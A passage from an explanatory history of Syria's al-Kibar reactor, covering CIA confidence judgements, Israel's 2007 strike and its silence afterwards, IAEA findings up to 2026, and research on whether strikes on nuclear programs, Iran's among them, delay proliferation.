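25 MW × 300 days × 1 gram per megawatt-day = 7,500 grams, or 7.5 kg, of plutonium a year

This is just under the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The figure of 1 gram per megawatt-day overstated Osirak's output, but it suits al-Kibar because engineers derived it from reactors that, like al-Kibar, used natural uranium fuel. A new reactor rarely runs for 300 days in its first year, and 200 days would have yielded 5 kg. Al-Kibar was smaller than Osirak but could have made about as much plutonium, with no French staff in the building and without inspectors knowing it existed.

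### Hayden's four judgements

In June 2007 Hayden presented the CIA's findings to Bush, Vice President Dick Cheney and other senior officials. The journalist Bob Woodward later published a participant's account of what Hayden said. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist, quotes that account in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011).

| Judgement | Hayden's confidence |
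|---|---|
| The building was a reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on a nuclear reactor program for ten years | High |
| North Korea had built the reactor | Medium |
| The reactor belonged to a nuclear weapons program | Low |

A confidence level describes how well the evidence supports a judgement, not how likely the judgement is to be true. In 2007 American intelligence agencies explained that low confidence generally meant their information was questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated. An analyst can consider something probable and still have low confidence in it, as a doctor might suspect an illness before seeing test results.

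The photographs and the design showed that North Koreans had helped. They were weaker evidence of how the work was divided, because Syria could have bought drawings, parts and advice and done much of the construction itself. This helps explain the gap between high and medium confidence on North Korea's role.

The reactor had no plausible use except in a weapons program, but the CIA had identified no reprocessing plant, no uranium fuel factory and no active work on a warhead, all of which such a program needs. The analysts also had a recent reason to distrust conclusions reached by ruling out alternatives. In 2002 American agencies had stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs, but no such programs were found after the invasion.

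Hayden's own accounts put the matter more strongly. In the Ynet interview, he says he told Bush that the Syrians were building a reactor and that it was "part of a weapons program". In a 2011 Washington Post article, which Makovsky quotes, he wrote that he told Bush the same thing and that the CIA "could conceive of no alternative uses" for the reactor. He added that because the agency could not identify the other essentials of a weapons program, it "cautiously characterized this finding as 'low confidence'".

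On this reading, Hayden gave Bush a conclusion and then warned him about the evidence behind it. The government's public statements in April 2008 fit this reading. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. According to The Jerusalem Post's *White House statement*, officials told reporters that they had high confidence in North Korea's involvement but were less sure about weapons development, partly because there was no reprocessing facility.

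The two accounts still partly disagree. Woodward reports that Hayden emphasized the low rating and later told others he had shaped the briefing to discourage a strike because the intelligence was weak. In the later interview, Hayden emphasized the conclusion instead. By then Israel had destroyed the reactor without starting a war, and Hayden conceded that his analysts had been wrong to predict Syrian retaliation, so he had less reason to emphasize the doubts. The rating mattered in 2007 because Bush cited the lack of a firm judgement on weapons when he refused to attack.

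### The missing reprocessing plant

Al-Kibar would have needed a large plant to reprocess its fuel. Its core held about 50 tonnes of uranium, so the 7.5 kg of plutonium from a year's operation would have been spread through the metal at about 150 grams per tonne. To get enough for one bomb, Syria would have had to dissolve the entire core by remote control behind heavy shielding. Leaving the fuel in the reactor for two or three years would have produced more plutonium per tonne but delayed the first supply. The CIA searched for a reprocessing plant at the site and in the surrounding region and found none.

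Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk, could not see why that was reassuring, since Syria might have had a reprocessing plant that nobody had found. He pointed to a 1978 report by US government auditors on how quickly and secretly a country could build one. David Albright, the former inspector, told Makovsky that nobody had found such a plant in Syria by 2012, but that Syria had not let anyone look for one.

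A simpler possibility is that Syria had not yet built a reprocessing plant. A reactor has to run for many months before its fuel contains a useful amount of plutonium, and the fuel then has to cool for several more. In the summer of 2007 Syria was still at least a year from having anything to reprocess, so the absence of a plant was weak evidence about whether it eventually planned to build one.

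If Syria had no means of extracting plutonium, the reactor alone would not have given it a bomb, and other governments would have had more time to act. This is a good argument that a Syrian weapon was further off, but a much weaker argument that the reactor was not meant for weapons, because Syria had no obvious reason to hide a research project in the desert.

Lewis found the missing fuel factory equally puzzling. He wondered whether the CIA had privately concluded that Syria had no fuel for the reactor and no realistic way to get any, and he asked how anyone could be confident of that. Nineteen years after the briefing, inspectors showed that it would have been a mistake to be so confident.

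### The IAEA's investigation, 2008–2011

The United States told the IAEA about the reactor in April 2008, more than seven months after Israel destroyed it. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, promised to investigate. According to VOA, he noted that Syria's safeguards agreement required it to report the planning and construction of any nuclear facility.

By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium that did not match any material Syria had declared. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli munitions, but the IAEA thought this unlikely. Syria then refused further visits and maintained that the destroyed building had been an ordinary military facility.

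Without access, the agency had to work from satellite images, the particles and information from member states. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The information it had received also suggested North Korean help, according to *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026). In June the IAEA's Board of Governors found Syria in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

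Syria's civil war, which began that year, stopped the investigation and raised a new worry about the fuel. A reactor like al-Kibar needs about 50 tonnes of natural uranium metal, and nobody outside Syria could say where it was. Carnegie Endowment (2013) discussed reports of uranium stored near Damascus and the possibility that Syria would ship it to Iran. The Islamic State group occupied the reactor site for a time, and NTI still listed the whereabouts of any uranium there as unknown.

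### What inspectors found after Assad

Progress resumed in 2024, when Bashar al-Assad's government, shortly before rebels overthrew it, let inspectors take samples at three places the IAEA believed were connected with the reactor. Some press reports say the samples came from the reactor site. At one of the three places, inspectors found particles of processed natural uranium. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that some of these particles were consistent with the conversion of ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step toward making fuel. In June 2025 Syria's new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised the agency unrestricted access.

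The largest discovery came from the Syrians. On 17 July 2026 the new government wrote to the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material. American officials told Axios it was yellowcake, according to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026). When Grossi and his inspectors visited in August, they found uranium metal, much of it made into fuel rods. They had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it, Grossi said, as reported in Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). The store was outside Damascus, and the team was also shown a separate site holding large quantities of graphite, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

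In its latest report to member states, sent on 1 September 2026, the IAEA put the total at about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. That is close to the amount analysts had been unable to account for over many years. The fuel had been made in Syria, at a plant the old government never declared. On 29 August, inspectors returned to al-Kibar, where Syrian excavation had uncovered cooling structures "consistent with" those of a reactor.

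Accounts of the main finding differ in how certain they are. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, writes that the IAEA confirmed the site was "very likely" a reactor. The EU's (2026) statement to the board summarizes the IAEA's report without that qualification, listing an undeclared gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor under construction, similar to the one at Yongbyon. The IAEA also required Syria to submit design information for the reactor, as it would for any real facility, so "very likely" understates the evidence.

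On 9 September the board accepted by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. The findings can now be compared with what American intelligence knew when Hayden briefed Bush.

| Part of the program | Known to the CIA in June 2007 | Reported by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Identified from the photographs | Confirmed as under construction |
| Fuel plant | Not found | Confirmed, in Syria |
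| Fuel | Not found | About 55 tonnes of rods |
| Reprocessing plant | Not found | One place connected with "planned reprocessing activities" |
| Work on a warhead | Not found | None reported |

The fuel plant existed, but the CIA had not found it. Public accounts do not give the date when the last rods were finished, but Syria had little reason to make more after losing the reactor, so most of the fuel was probably ready or close to ready by September 2007. According to an American video released in 2008, the reactor could have started at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely. That estimate is more believable now that the fuel is known to have existed.

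The evidence on reprocessing is thinner. The phrase about planned activities comes from the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), which reports that the same place also served as temporary storage for construction materials. A plan to reprocess fits a weapons program much better than any civilian purpose, since Syria had no power reactors that could have used the plutonium. But Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* points out that the IAEA does not claim Syria ever operated a reprocessing plant or separated plutonium. Grossi called the reactor a "very serious proliferation concern" and added that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged".

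The agency saw no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations where it took samples in August, but it is still waiting for the results. It has not explained publicly where Syria got 73 tonnes of uranium. In *Syria*, Britain's statement at the board meeting, Farrey (2026) looked forward to updates on the uranium's origin, which she said would help explain how the secret activities happened and prevent a repeat.

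## Why did Israel strike Syria in September 2007 and then stay silent?

Israel bombed al-Kibar because its leaders thought the reactor could start at any time and they had failed to persuade the United States to destroy it. They said nothing about the attack because they expected Assad to avoid a war if he could pretend he had lost nothing important. Assad did not retaliate, and Israel did not admit the strike until March 2018.

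### Olmert's small group

Ehud Olmert was already in political trouble when the Mossad showed him the photographs on 8 March 2007. The previous summer he had fought an inconclusive war against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. In late April an official inquiry, the Winograd Commission, reported that he had made military decisions "hastily", and his approval rating fell to 3 percent. *Red Light, Green Light*, Doran's review of Yaakov Katz's book on the strike, describes this background. Doran worked on the Middle East in the Bush White House until April 2007.

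Olmert had also been exploring peace with Syria. In February he had asked the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, to find out whether Assad would agree to secret talks. Assad agreed in April, by which time Olmert had decided to destroy the reactor.

Olmert moved the important meetings to his official residence because too many people could see who visited his office. He briefed three former prime ministers there one at a time, including Benjamin Netanyahu, who led the opposition. From late March, the defense minister, the army's chief of staff and the heads of the three intelligence services met most Fridays. According to Makovsky, every member of this group signed a secrecy agreement.

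### The approach to Washington

Begin had not consulted the Americans before bombing Osirak, but Olmert told them about al-Kibar within six weeks of seeing the photographs, because he hoped they would bomb it themselves. On 18 April his defense minister, Amir Peretz, told the visiting American defense secretary, Robert Gates. Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, then took the evidence to Washington with two of Olmert's aides and showed it to Vice President Cheney and the national security adviser, Stephen Hadley.

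Hadley set up a committee to work out the options and deliberately gave it a dull name, the Drafting Committee. Its members could not circulate the options on government computers or take papers out of the White House Situation Room. Several doubted that diplomacy could work, because Assad might stall until the reactor was running and an attack had become too dangerous.

Few senior officials wanted an American attack either. The United States was already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Gates half-joked that every administration gets one preemptive war against a Muslim country and this one had already used its own. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, feared a wider war with Syria and Hezbollah, and the fighting in 2006 had lowered her opinion of the Israeli army. She was also invested in talks about North Korea's nuclear program and in a Middle East peace conference planned for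 later that year.

Cheney disagreed with them. After North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, Bush had warned that he would hold it "fully accountable" if it passed nuclear material to others. Cheney thought that if the United States tolerated a North Korean reactor in Syria, nobody would believe such warnings. He preferred an American strike but would have accepted an Israeli one.

### Bush's refusal

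On 17 June Bush met his advisers and heard that the CIA judged, with low confidence, that al-Kibar was part of a weapons program. Two days later Olmert urged him to attack, arguing that an American strike would also warn Iran. Olmert said Israel would destroy the reactor alone if it had to.

Bush refused in July. In his memoir, which Makovsky quotes, he recalls telling Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". He had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that did not exist. The low rating reflected thin evidence rather than real doubt about the reactor's purpose, but he would have had a hard time explaining that to Congress after another war.

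A higher rating might not have changed Bush's answer. Rice and Gates also feared a wider war, and firmer evidence about Syria's intentions would not have reduced that danger. Doran thinks Bush was instinctively closer to Cheney but could not order an attack that no other senior adviser supported. The rating gave Bush a reason he could defend in public for a decision that most of his advisers already wanted.

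Accounts differ on what Bush proposed instead. According to Makovsky, Bush wanted to send an envoy to Damascus with an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the Security Council's five permanent members. According to Katz, Bush proposed that Rice fly to Jerusalem and join Olmert at a press conference to refer the matter to the IAEA and the United Nations. Under either plan, Assad would have learned before any strike that Israel had found the reactor.

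Olmert could not accept a diplomatic effort that would warn Syria before a strike. Elliott Abrams, a deputy national security adviser, asked what would then stop Assad from putting a kindergarten near the site or moving in anti-aircraft weapons. If diplomacy then failed, Israel might no longer have been able to strike without unacceptable consequences. When Bush telephoned on 13 July, Olmert told him that Israel would destroy the reactor. "We will not get in your way," Bush answered, according to Doran.

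The two governments later argued over whether this amounted to permission. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), a senior American official said that Israel had neither asked for a green light nor received one. An Israeli general told Makovsky that Bush had not given a red light, and that Olmert "saw it as green". The general's description fits Bush's conduct better. Bush told his staff to do nothing that would preempt Israel, and the two countries' intelligence services kept working together, although the Americans deny supplying targeting information.

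### A deadline without a date

Al-Kibar stood about 800 metres from the Euphrates and depended on it for cooling. Pumps would have drawn river water into an underground tank and through heat exchangers, where it would have absorbed the reactor's heat, and a separate pipe would have returned it to the river. Israeli leaders feared that bombing the reactor after it had started would contaminate the Euphrates, which flows into Iraq. Begin had made a similar argument about Osirak and fallout over Baghdad.

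Israel knew much less about when the al-Kibar reactor would start than it had about Osirak, where French contractors worked to a schedule and France supplied the fuel. At al-Kibar, outsiders could only watch the exterior. Syria finished the pipeline and pump house in early August 2007, and after that the reactor needed no more work that would be visible from outside. Some testing probably remained, but an American intelligence official told reporters at the 2008 briefing that "we had to assume they could throw the switch at any time". Israel could therefore no longer expect a warning before the reactor started, and by that measure its deadline had passed a month before the strike.

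Ehud Barak, who replaced Peretz as defense minister in June, questioned whether starting the reactor would rule out an attack. He told the security cabinet, which must approve any military action likely to lead to war, that a careful strike soon after startup would not contaminate the river.

The physics partly supports him, because a week of low-power testing would have left only a few grams of fission products in the core, as at Osirak. But to strike in that brief interval, Israel would have had to know when the reactor started, and a test at such low power might have produced few signs detectable from outside.

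### The dispute between Olmert and Barak

Barak said he feared another war like the one in 2006 and wanted to give the army's northern command more time to prepare for Syrian retaliation. Olmert suspected that Barak was instead waiting for the Winograd Commission's final report, due around the end of the year. If the report forced Olmert out, Barak could become prime minister and lead the attack himself.

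Barak has called these claims "made up fabrications". In *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007*, he told Ynet that he began every meeting by saying Israel must destroy the reactor. He said he disagreed with Olmert only in wanting to move more slowly. He complained to Katz that Olmert showed little interest in the details, as Olmert had in 2006.

Nobody outside the room can know what Barak hoped for, but his military argument was reasonable because the army did need time. It spent the summer preparing for a war with Syria, and held exercises only at battalion and brigade level so that the Syrians would not notice.

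Critics accused Begin in 1981 of bombing a reactor to win an election. That charge is much harder to make against Olmert. He had 3 percent approval and badly needed a success, so politics may have been one of his motives. But an attack that Israel would refuse to admit was a poor way to win votes, and his popularity never recovered.

### The fear of a leak

Involving Washington raised the risk of a leak. By September about 2,000 people knew of the reactor, according to Doran, and any of them could have alerted Assad by talking to a journalist.

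At the start of that month, the Israeli government learned that American journalists were pursuing the story. Ynet cites a senior intelligence official who said an American journalist had asked the Israeli embassy in Washington whether Israel knew of a Syrian military reactor. The Jerusalem Post's *After a decade Israel admits* reports that Fox News had asked the Pentagon for information under the Freedom of Information Act. The two reports may describe the same inquiry at different stages.

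On 5 September, after about half a dozen sessions in five weeks, the security cabinet met for the last time and voted to strike, with one minister abstaining. It left the timing to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni, who set the strike for that night. Olmert's aide had told the White House on 1 September that preparations were almost complete, so the press inquiry probably brought the attack forward by days or weeks and ended Barak's case for waiting.

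Israeli aircraft bombed and destroyed the reactor shortly before one in the morning on 6 September. Makovsky, Ynet and The Jerusalem Post all report eight aircraft, four F-15s and four F-16s, though an earlier press report gave ten. Makovsky and The Jerusalem Post put the explosives at 17 tons, and Ynet at 24. The strike killed at least ten workers, and perhaps as many as three dozen.

### How the silence was meant to work

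Israel stayed silent to give Assad what Israeli officials called a "zone of denial", room to hide the loss of the reactor and avoid retaliating. The pressure on a leader to retaliate for a bombing grows with what his people, his army and his allies believe he has lost. Psychologists who had studied Assad for the Israeli army thought he would prefer to hide the loss if Israel let him. Building the reactor in secret had violated Syria's agreement with the IAEA, and admitting that Israel had found and destroyed it would have been humiliating.

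The army had considered a wide air campaign, a narrow air strike and a ground raid. The government chose the narrow strike partly because Syria could more easily play it down. The site's remote location also helped, since few people were near enough to see what had happened.

Israel then had to avoid publicly taking credit. Its military censor kept the details out of the Israeli press, while officials privately briefed Egypt and Jordan and asked their leaders not to comment. Olmert flew to Moscow to explain the strike to Russia, which had close ties with Assad.

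The Americans also had to keep quiet, though some did not want to. Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project, but Rice argued for respecting Israel's request because she wanted to protect the talks with North Korea. She won, and that autumn the administration briefed only 22 members of Congress.

Assad needed a story in which Syria had lost nothing. The state news agency announced that air defenses had driven off Israeli aircraft, which had dropped munitions on empty land. Three weeks later, Assad told the BBC that Israel had bombed an unused military building. He reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". His ambassador to the United Nations kept insisting that nothing had been bombed. The versions contradicted one another, but Andrew Tabler, an American Syria specialist then in Damascus, told Makovsky that people there believed the government.

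Syria also had to get rid of the ruins. Workers covered the exposed reactor vessel with tarpaulins, did much of the work at night, and cut holes in the building, probably to remove heavy equipment. On 10 October they blew up the remains, and by the end of the month they had buried them. Syria later put a light metal building on top and began laying a pipe from the site's pumps to a water-treatment plant. American officials took this for another disguise.

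The demolition backfired in one respect, because stripping away the outer walls briefly exposed the reinforced concrete inside to satellites. The officials at the 2008 briefing said these structures matched the computer model that analysts had built from the stolen photographs.

Clearing the site helped both Israel and Syria, because Assad could more easily do nothing when there was less to see. It also hampered the IAEA's investigation, because the best evidence was buried or gone by the time inspectors arrived.

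### How the secret came out

Israel admitted the strike almost ten years after the United States confirmed it, and Assad's government never admitted that the building was a reactor.

| When | What became public |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2007 | Syria reported an Israeli incursion but denied any damage |
| Later in September 2007 | Netanyahu let slip on Israeli television that he had been briefed on the attack |
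| About a month after the strike | Assad had admitted that a building was hit, and the Israeli censor allowed reports of an attack in Syria without naming the target |
| 24 April 2008 | The United States said that Israel had destroyed a reactor built with North Korean help |
| March 2018 | Israel admitted the strike |

Foreign newspapers were describing a reactor within weeks, but the method could still work as long as no government involved confirmed the story. Without confirmation, Assad could call it a rumor.

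Syria did not retaliate, as the psychologists had predicted, but that doesn't prove Israel's silence was the reason. Assad had also stayed out of the 2006 war, which was fought openly, and he may have judged that Syria would lose. He did not retaliate after the American announcement of April 2008 either. A senior official argued at the briefing that enough time had passed by then for the danger to recede. On that view, the silence mattered most in the first weeks, when the pressure on Assad was greatest. This is plausible, but Syria's weakness would explain the same facts. Assad also agreed to indirect peace talks with Israel, which began in Turkey in February 2008. According to Israeli officials, the two sides never mentioned al-Kibar.

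The Bush administration said it spoke out in 2008 to press North Korea for a fuller account of its nuclear work and to draw attention to the danger of secret programs in Iran. The Washington Times (2008) reported that members of Congress had also lost patience and complained of a "veil of secrecy". Congressional aides suspected that the administration also wanted to get the bad news out early to protect the North Korean talks from critics later.

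Bush had asked for Olmert's consent before briefing more members of Congress, and Olmert gave it but kept the restrictions in Israel. For another ten years, Israeli journalists had to attribute the story to "foreign reports". By the time the censor lifted the restrictions in March 2018, admitting the strike carried little risk. Syria had been in civil war for seven years, and Israel had attacked arms convoys and Iranian positions there many times.

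### Why Syria did not rebuild

No public evidence shows that Syria tried to build a second reactor. American officials said in 2008 that they were watching for one, and The National's *IAEA to visit Syria over nuclear material left by Assad regime* (2026) reports that most of the program's remaining sites were inactive after 2007. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, started a secret enrichment effort within months of losing Osirak.

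The strike itself is the simplest explanation for why Syria did not try again. It destroyed about six years of construction and showed Assad that Israel could find his most closely guarded project. Other events also made a new attempt harder. On 1 August 2008 snipers killed Muhammad Suleiman, the general who had run the project, at his seaside house. Makovsky writes that Israeli agents are believed to have killed him, though Israel has never acknowledged it. The IAEA was also investigating Syria, and after the disclosure North Korea would have found it harder to send engineers and equipment unnoticed.

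The civil war that began in the spring of 2011 makes the strike's lasting effect almost impossible to measure. Syria had begun al-Kibar in about 2001 and was finishing it in 2007. If it had started a replacement the day after the strike and worked at the same speed, it would have finished in 2013, two years into the war. Assad therefore had less than four years to rebuild before the war, which is too short a time to show whether Israel had changed his mind or only delayed him.

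The war also gave Israelis a new argument for the strike. The Islamic State group later held the area around al-Kibar, and Amos Yadlin, who headed military intelligence in 2007, has said that the strike prevented "a Middle East no one would have wanted to live in". At 5 to 7.5 kg a year, a reactor that started in late 2007 could have produced roughly 15 to 25 kg of plutonium by the time the war began. Most or all of it might still have been in radioactive fuel, since Syria is not known to have had a plant to extract it. Rebels could not easily have made a bomb from that fuel, but they could have spread it. Yadlin is describing a real benefit, though nobody planning the strike in 2007 could have foreseen it.

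Syria kept its uranium after the strike. The hidden store that inspectors visited in 2026 held about enough fuel rods for a reactor like the one Israel destroyed. Assad may have kept the fuel so that he could try again, or because declaring it would have exposed 17 years of denials. Israel bombed the entrances to the store after Assad's government fell, according to The National, so it evidently still thought the uranium was dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that the IAEA has since installed cameras there, and that its director general says Syria's new government will decide whether the uranium leaves the country.

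## Do strikes on nuclear programs usually work?

Osirak and al-Kibar are too few cases to show how strikes on nuclear programs usually turn out. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compared them with other attacks and found that peacetime strikes caused a modest delay and wartime attacks achieved less. Iran has since become a much harder test of such strikes. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in the war that began in February 2026. American analysts think the first attacks delayed an Iranian bomb by some months, and by May 2026 they saw no further delay from the second. Inspectors no longer know where Iran's enriched uranium is.

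### Sixteen attacks

After Israel bombed al-Kibar in 2007, Fuhrmann and Kreps began collecting cases since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered an attack but held back. In *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011), they assessed whether 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. By that standard, a raid that destroys a building still fails if the government could have had a bomb just as soon without that building.

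The peacetime attacks delayed the programs, though Kreps and Fuhrmann call the effect "rather modest". The wartime attacks were less effective because many missed their targets or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

The wartime strikes Fuhrmann describes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* had uneven results. The Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, the moderator Germany had chosen for its reactors. A British commando raid failed in 1942, and a raid that dropped hundreds of bombs in November 1943 set production back by a few months. During the 1980s Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr several times, with varying damage. In 1991 the American-led coalition missed Iraqi sites it did not know about. In 1993 American cruise missiles hit an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah that had survived the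 war. Fuhrmann thinks the strike significantly curtailed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program, but UN inspectors had been dismantling the program since 1991.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks which delayed a program came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least support. A government that waits for an imminent threat has a better legal case, but by then its enemy has more sites, material and trained people.

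### What leads a state to attack

An earlier statistical study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), identified three conditions that made states attack or seriously consider attacking nuclear programs between 1941 and 2000: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and divergent foreign policy interests.

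The estimated effect of past conflict on the likelihood of an attack was 2.845 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. Past conflict therefore clearly raises the likelihood of an attack, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the pattern would hold for new cases.

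Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter states. Some of Fuhrmann's own cases suggest otherwise. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. American officials decided against bombing nuclear sites in China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994, partly because of the likely military consequences. Fear of the consequences evidently prevents some attacks, even if it does not explain the overall pattern.

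In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They wrote that Iran's autocratic government made talk of an attack likely, but that an actual attack was less likely than the press suggested because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. In April and October 2024, Israel and Iran attacked each other's territory directly for the first time, so by June 2025 Iran fitted Fuhrmann and Kreps's profile of a likely target much better.

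### What so few cases can support

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear programs since 1941, Osirak and al-Kibar. People cite the same two strikes as precedents for the Begin Doctrine, so Fuhrmann and Kreps's evidence that peacetime strikes cause delay is not an independent check on those precedents. If such strikes worked only half the time, two in a row would still both succeed one time in four. Historians still dispute whether the Osirak strike delayed an Iraqi bomb at all, and if it didn't, al-Kibar is the only evidence that peacetime strikes cause delay.

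The larger set of 16 attacks is less informative than it looks, because they targeted only four governments' programs and several hit the same plant. The 1985 attack on Bushehr, for example, adds little evidence that is independent of the 1987 attack there.

Attackers also choose their targets, so the historical record mostly shows how strikes perform against targets that looked promising to the attacker. Israel bombed two unfinished reactors, each of which Fuhrmann calls the main "chokepoint" of its program, the facility it could not do without. India did not bomb Pakistan's Kahuta facility, the United States did not bomb China's sites, and both Pakistan and China went on to build bombs. This doesn't show that strikes would have stopped them, since the governments that held back may have been right to expect failure or a wider war.

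The cases are more useful for identifying what made some strikes effective. Fuhrmann and Kreps argue that it helped when facilities were concentrated, the attacker knew where they were, and the program depended on foreign suppliers, who may refuse to help again after an attack, as France did in Iraq. They warned in 2012 that anyone attacking Iran could not count on any of these conditions.

### The strikes of June 2025

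Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. In a speech that day, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps it had never taken before to turn that uranium into weapons. He said Iran could have a bomb within a year, or even a few months.

American agencies largely agreed that Iran could enrich enough uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months, according to Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran's nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged*, which summarizes a Reuters report. But in March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons program he suspended in 2003. President Trump said publicly that she was wrong.

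Iran's intentions, like Iraq's before the Osirak strike, were harder to judge than its capacity. But Begin could point to a start date for the reactor, whereas in 2025 Israel was warning about a decision by Iranian leaders. Foreign analysts cannot track the approach of such a decision the way they can track construction.

On 12 June, the day before the attack, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained undeclared nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, but the bombing prevented them, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026), and they have still not seen it.

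Israel continued its strikes until 24 June. Its targets included the Natanz enrichment site and a plant at Isfahan that converted uranium into the gas used in centrifuges. It also killed at least ten nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June with attacks on Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom.

### The war of 2026

Iran and the United States held indirect talks in Geneva in February 2026, with the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, advising on verification. In satellite images that month, the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It asked for access, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. This account comes from Tabnak's Persian version of an IAEA report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

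Trump started the war partly to stop Iran from getting a bomb, but most American strikes hit conventional forces and the industry that supplied them. Israel hit some nuclear facilities, according to Israel National News' *US report*. An attack on 29 March severely damaged the heavy-water plant at Khondab, which could have supplied a reactor for making bomb plutonium. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but American strikes were continuing in July.

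### A dispersed program compared with one reactor

Israel could destroy the whole reactor project at al-Kibar by bombing one building. Iran's program had several important sites, and by 2025 it had already made the material Israel most feared.

| | Osirak, 1981 | Al-Kibar, 2007 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main facilities | One reactor | One reactor | Enrichment, conversion and storage at several sites |
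| Position | Above ground | Above ground | Some deep underground |
| Highly enriched uranium | About 12.5 kg, supplied by France | None known | 440.9 kg, made in Iran |
| Source of skills and equipment | France and Italy | North Korea | Mostly Iranian |
| Operating when attacked | No | No | Yes |

Fuhrmann listed six places that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set Iran back significantly, including Natanz, the plant near Qom and the conversion center at Isfahan. He wrote this years before Iran declared the new Isfahan plant, so his list was incomplete. An attacker can't bomb a plant it doesn't know about, and centrifuges can be hidden in ordinary-looking buildings and tunnels.

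Iran could also replace equipment without asking a foreign government, because its own engineers knew how to make and run centrifuges. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected them to rebuild destroyed facilities relatively quickly. Israel tried to remove some of this knowledge by killing scientists, but a program that has trained people for decades does not depend on a dozen of them.

Iran's stock of enriched uranium is the largest difference. In June 2025, by the IAEA's estimate, it held 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent. By the agency's threshold of 25 kg, that is enough for about ten bombs:

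440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10 bombs

Iran would first have to enrich the uranium from 60 percent to about 90 percent, but by the standard formula for enrichment effort, it has already done about 98 percent of the work needed to get there from natural uranium. Natural uranium containing 1 kg of uranium-235 weighs about 140 kg. Removing uranium-238 reduces that to 1.7 kg at 60 percent enrichment and 1.1 kg at 90 percent.

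The whole stock is also easy to move. As gas, it would weigh about 650 kg without its containers, whereas al-Kibar was a fixed reactor whose core needed some 50 tonnes of natural uranium. Bombing centrifuge plants stops a country from adding to such a stock, but the country keeps whatever it has already made and hidden.

Israel's success at Osirak probably encouraged Iran to disperse and bury its nuclear sites. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought Iran had learned from the attacks on Iraq and Syria to spread its program out, much as Iraq dispersed its factories after 1981. Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, has said that his country built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). He has reason to present secrecy as self-defense, but an underground plant makes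 little commercial sense unless it might be attacked. Peter Ford predicted in his thesis on Osirak, as summarized on History News Network, that such precautions would make later strikes less effective.

### How much damage did the strikes do?

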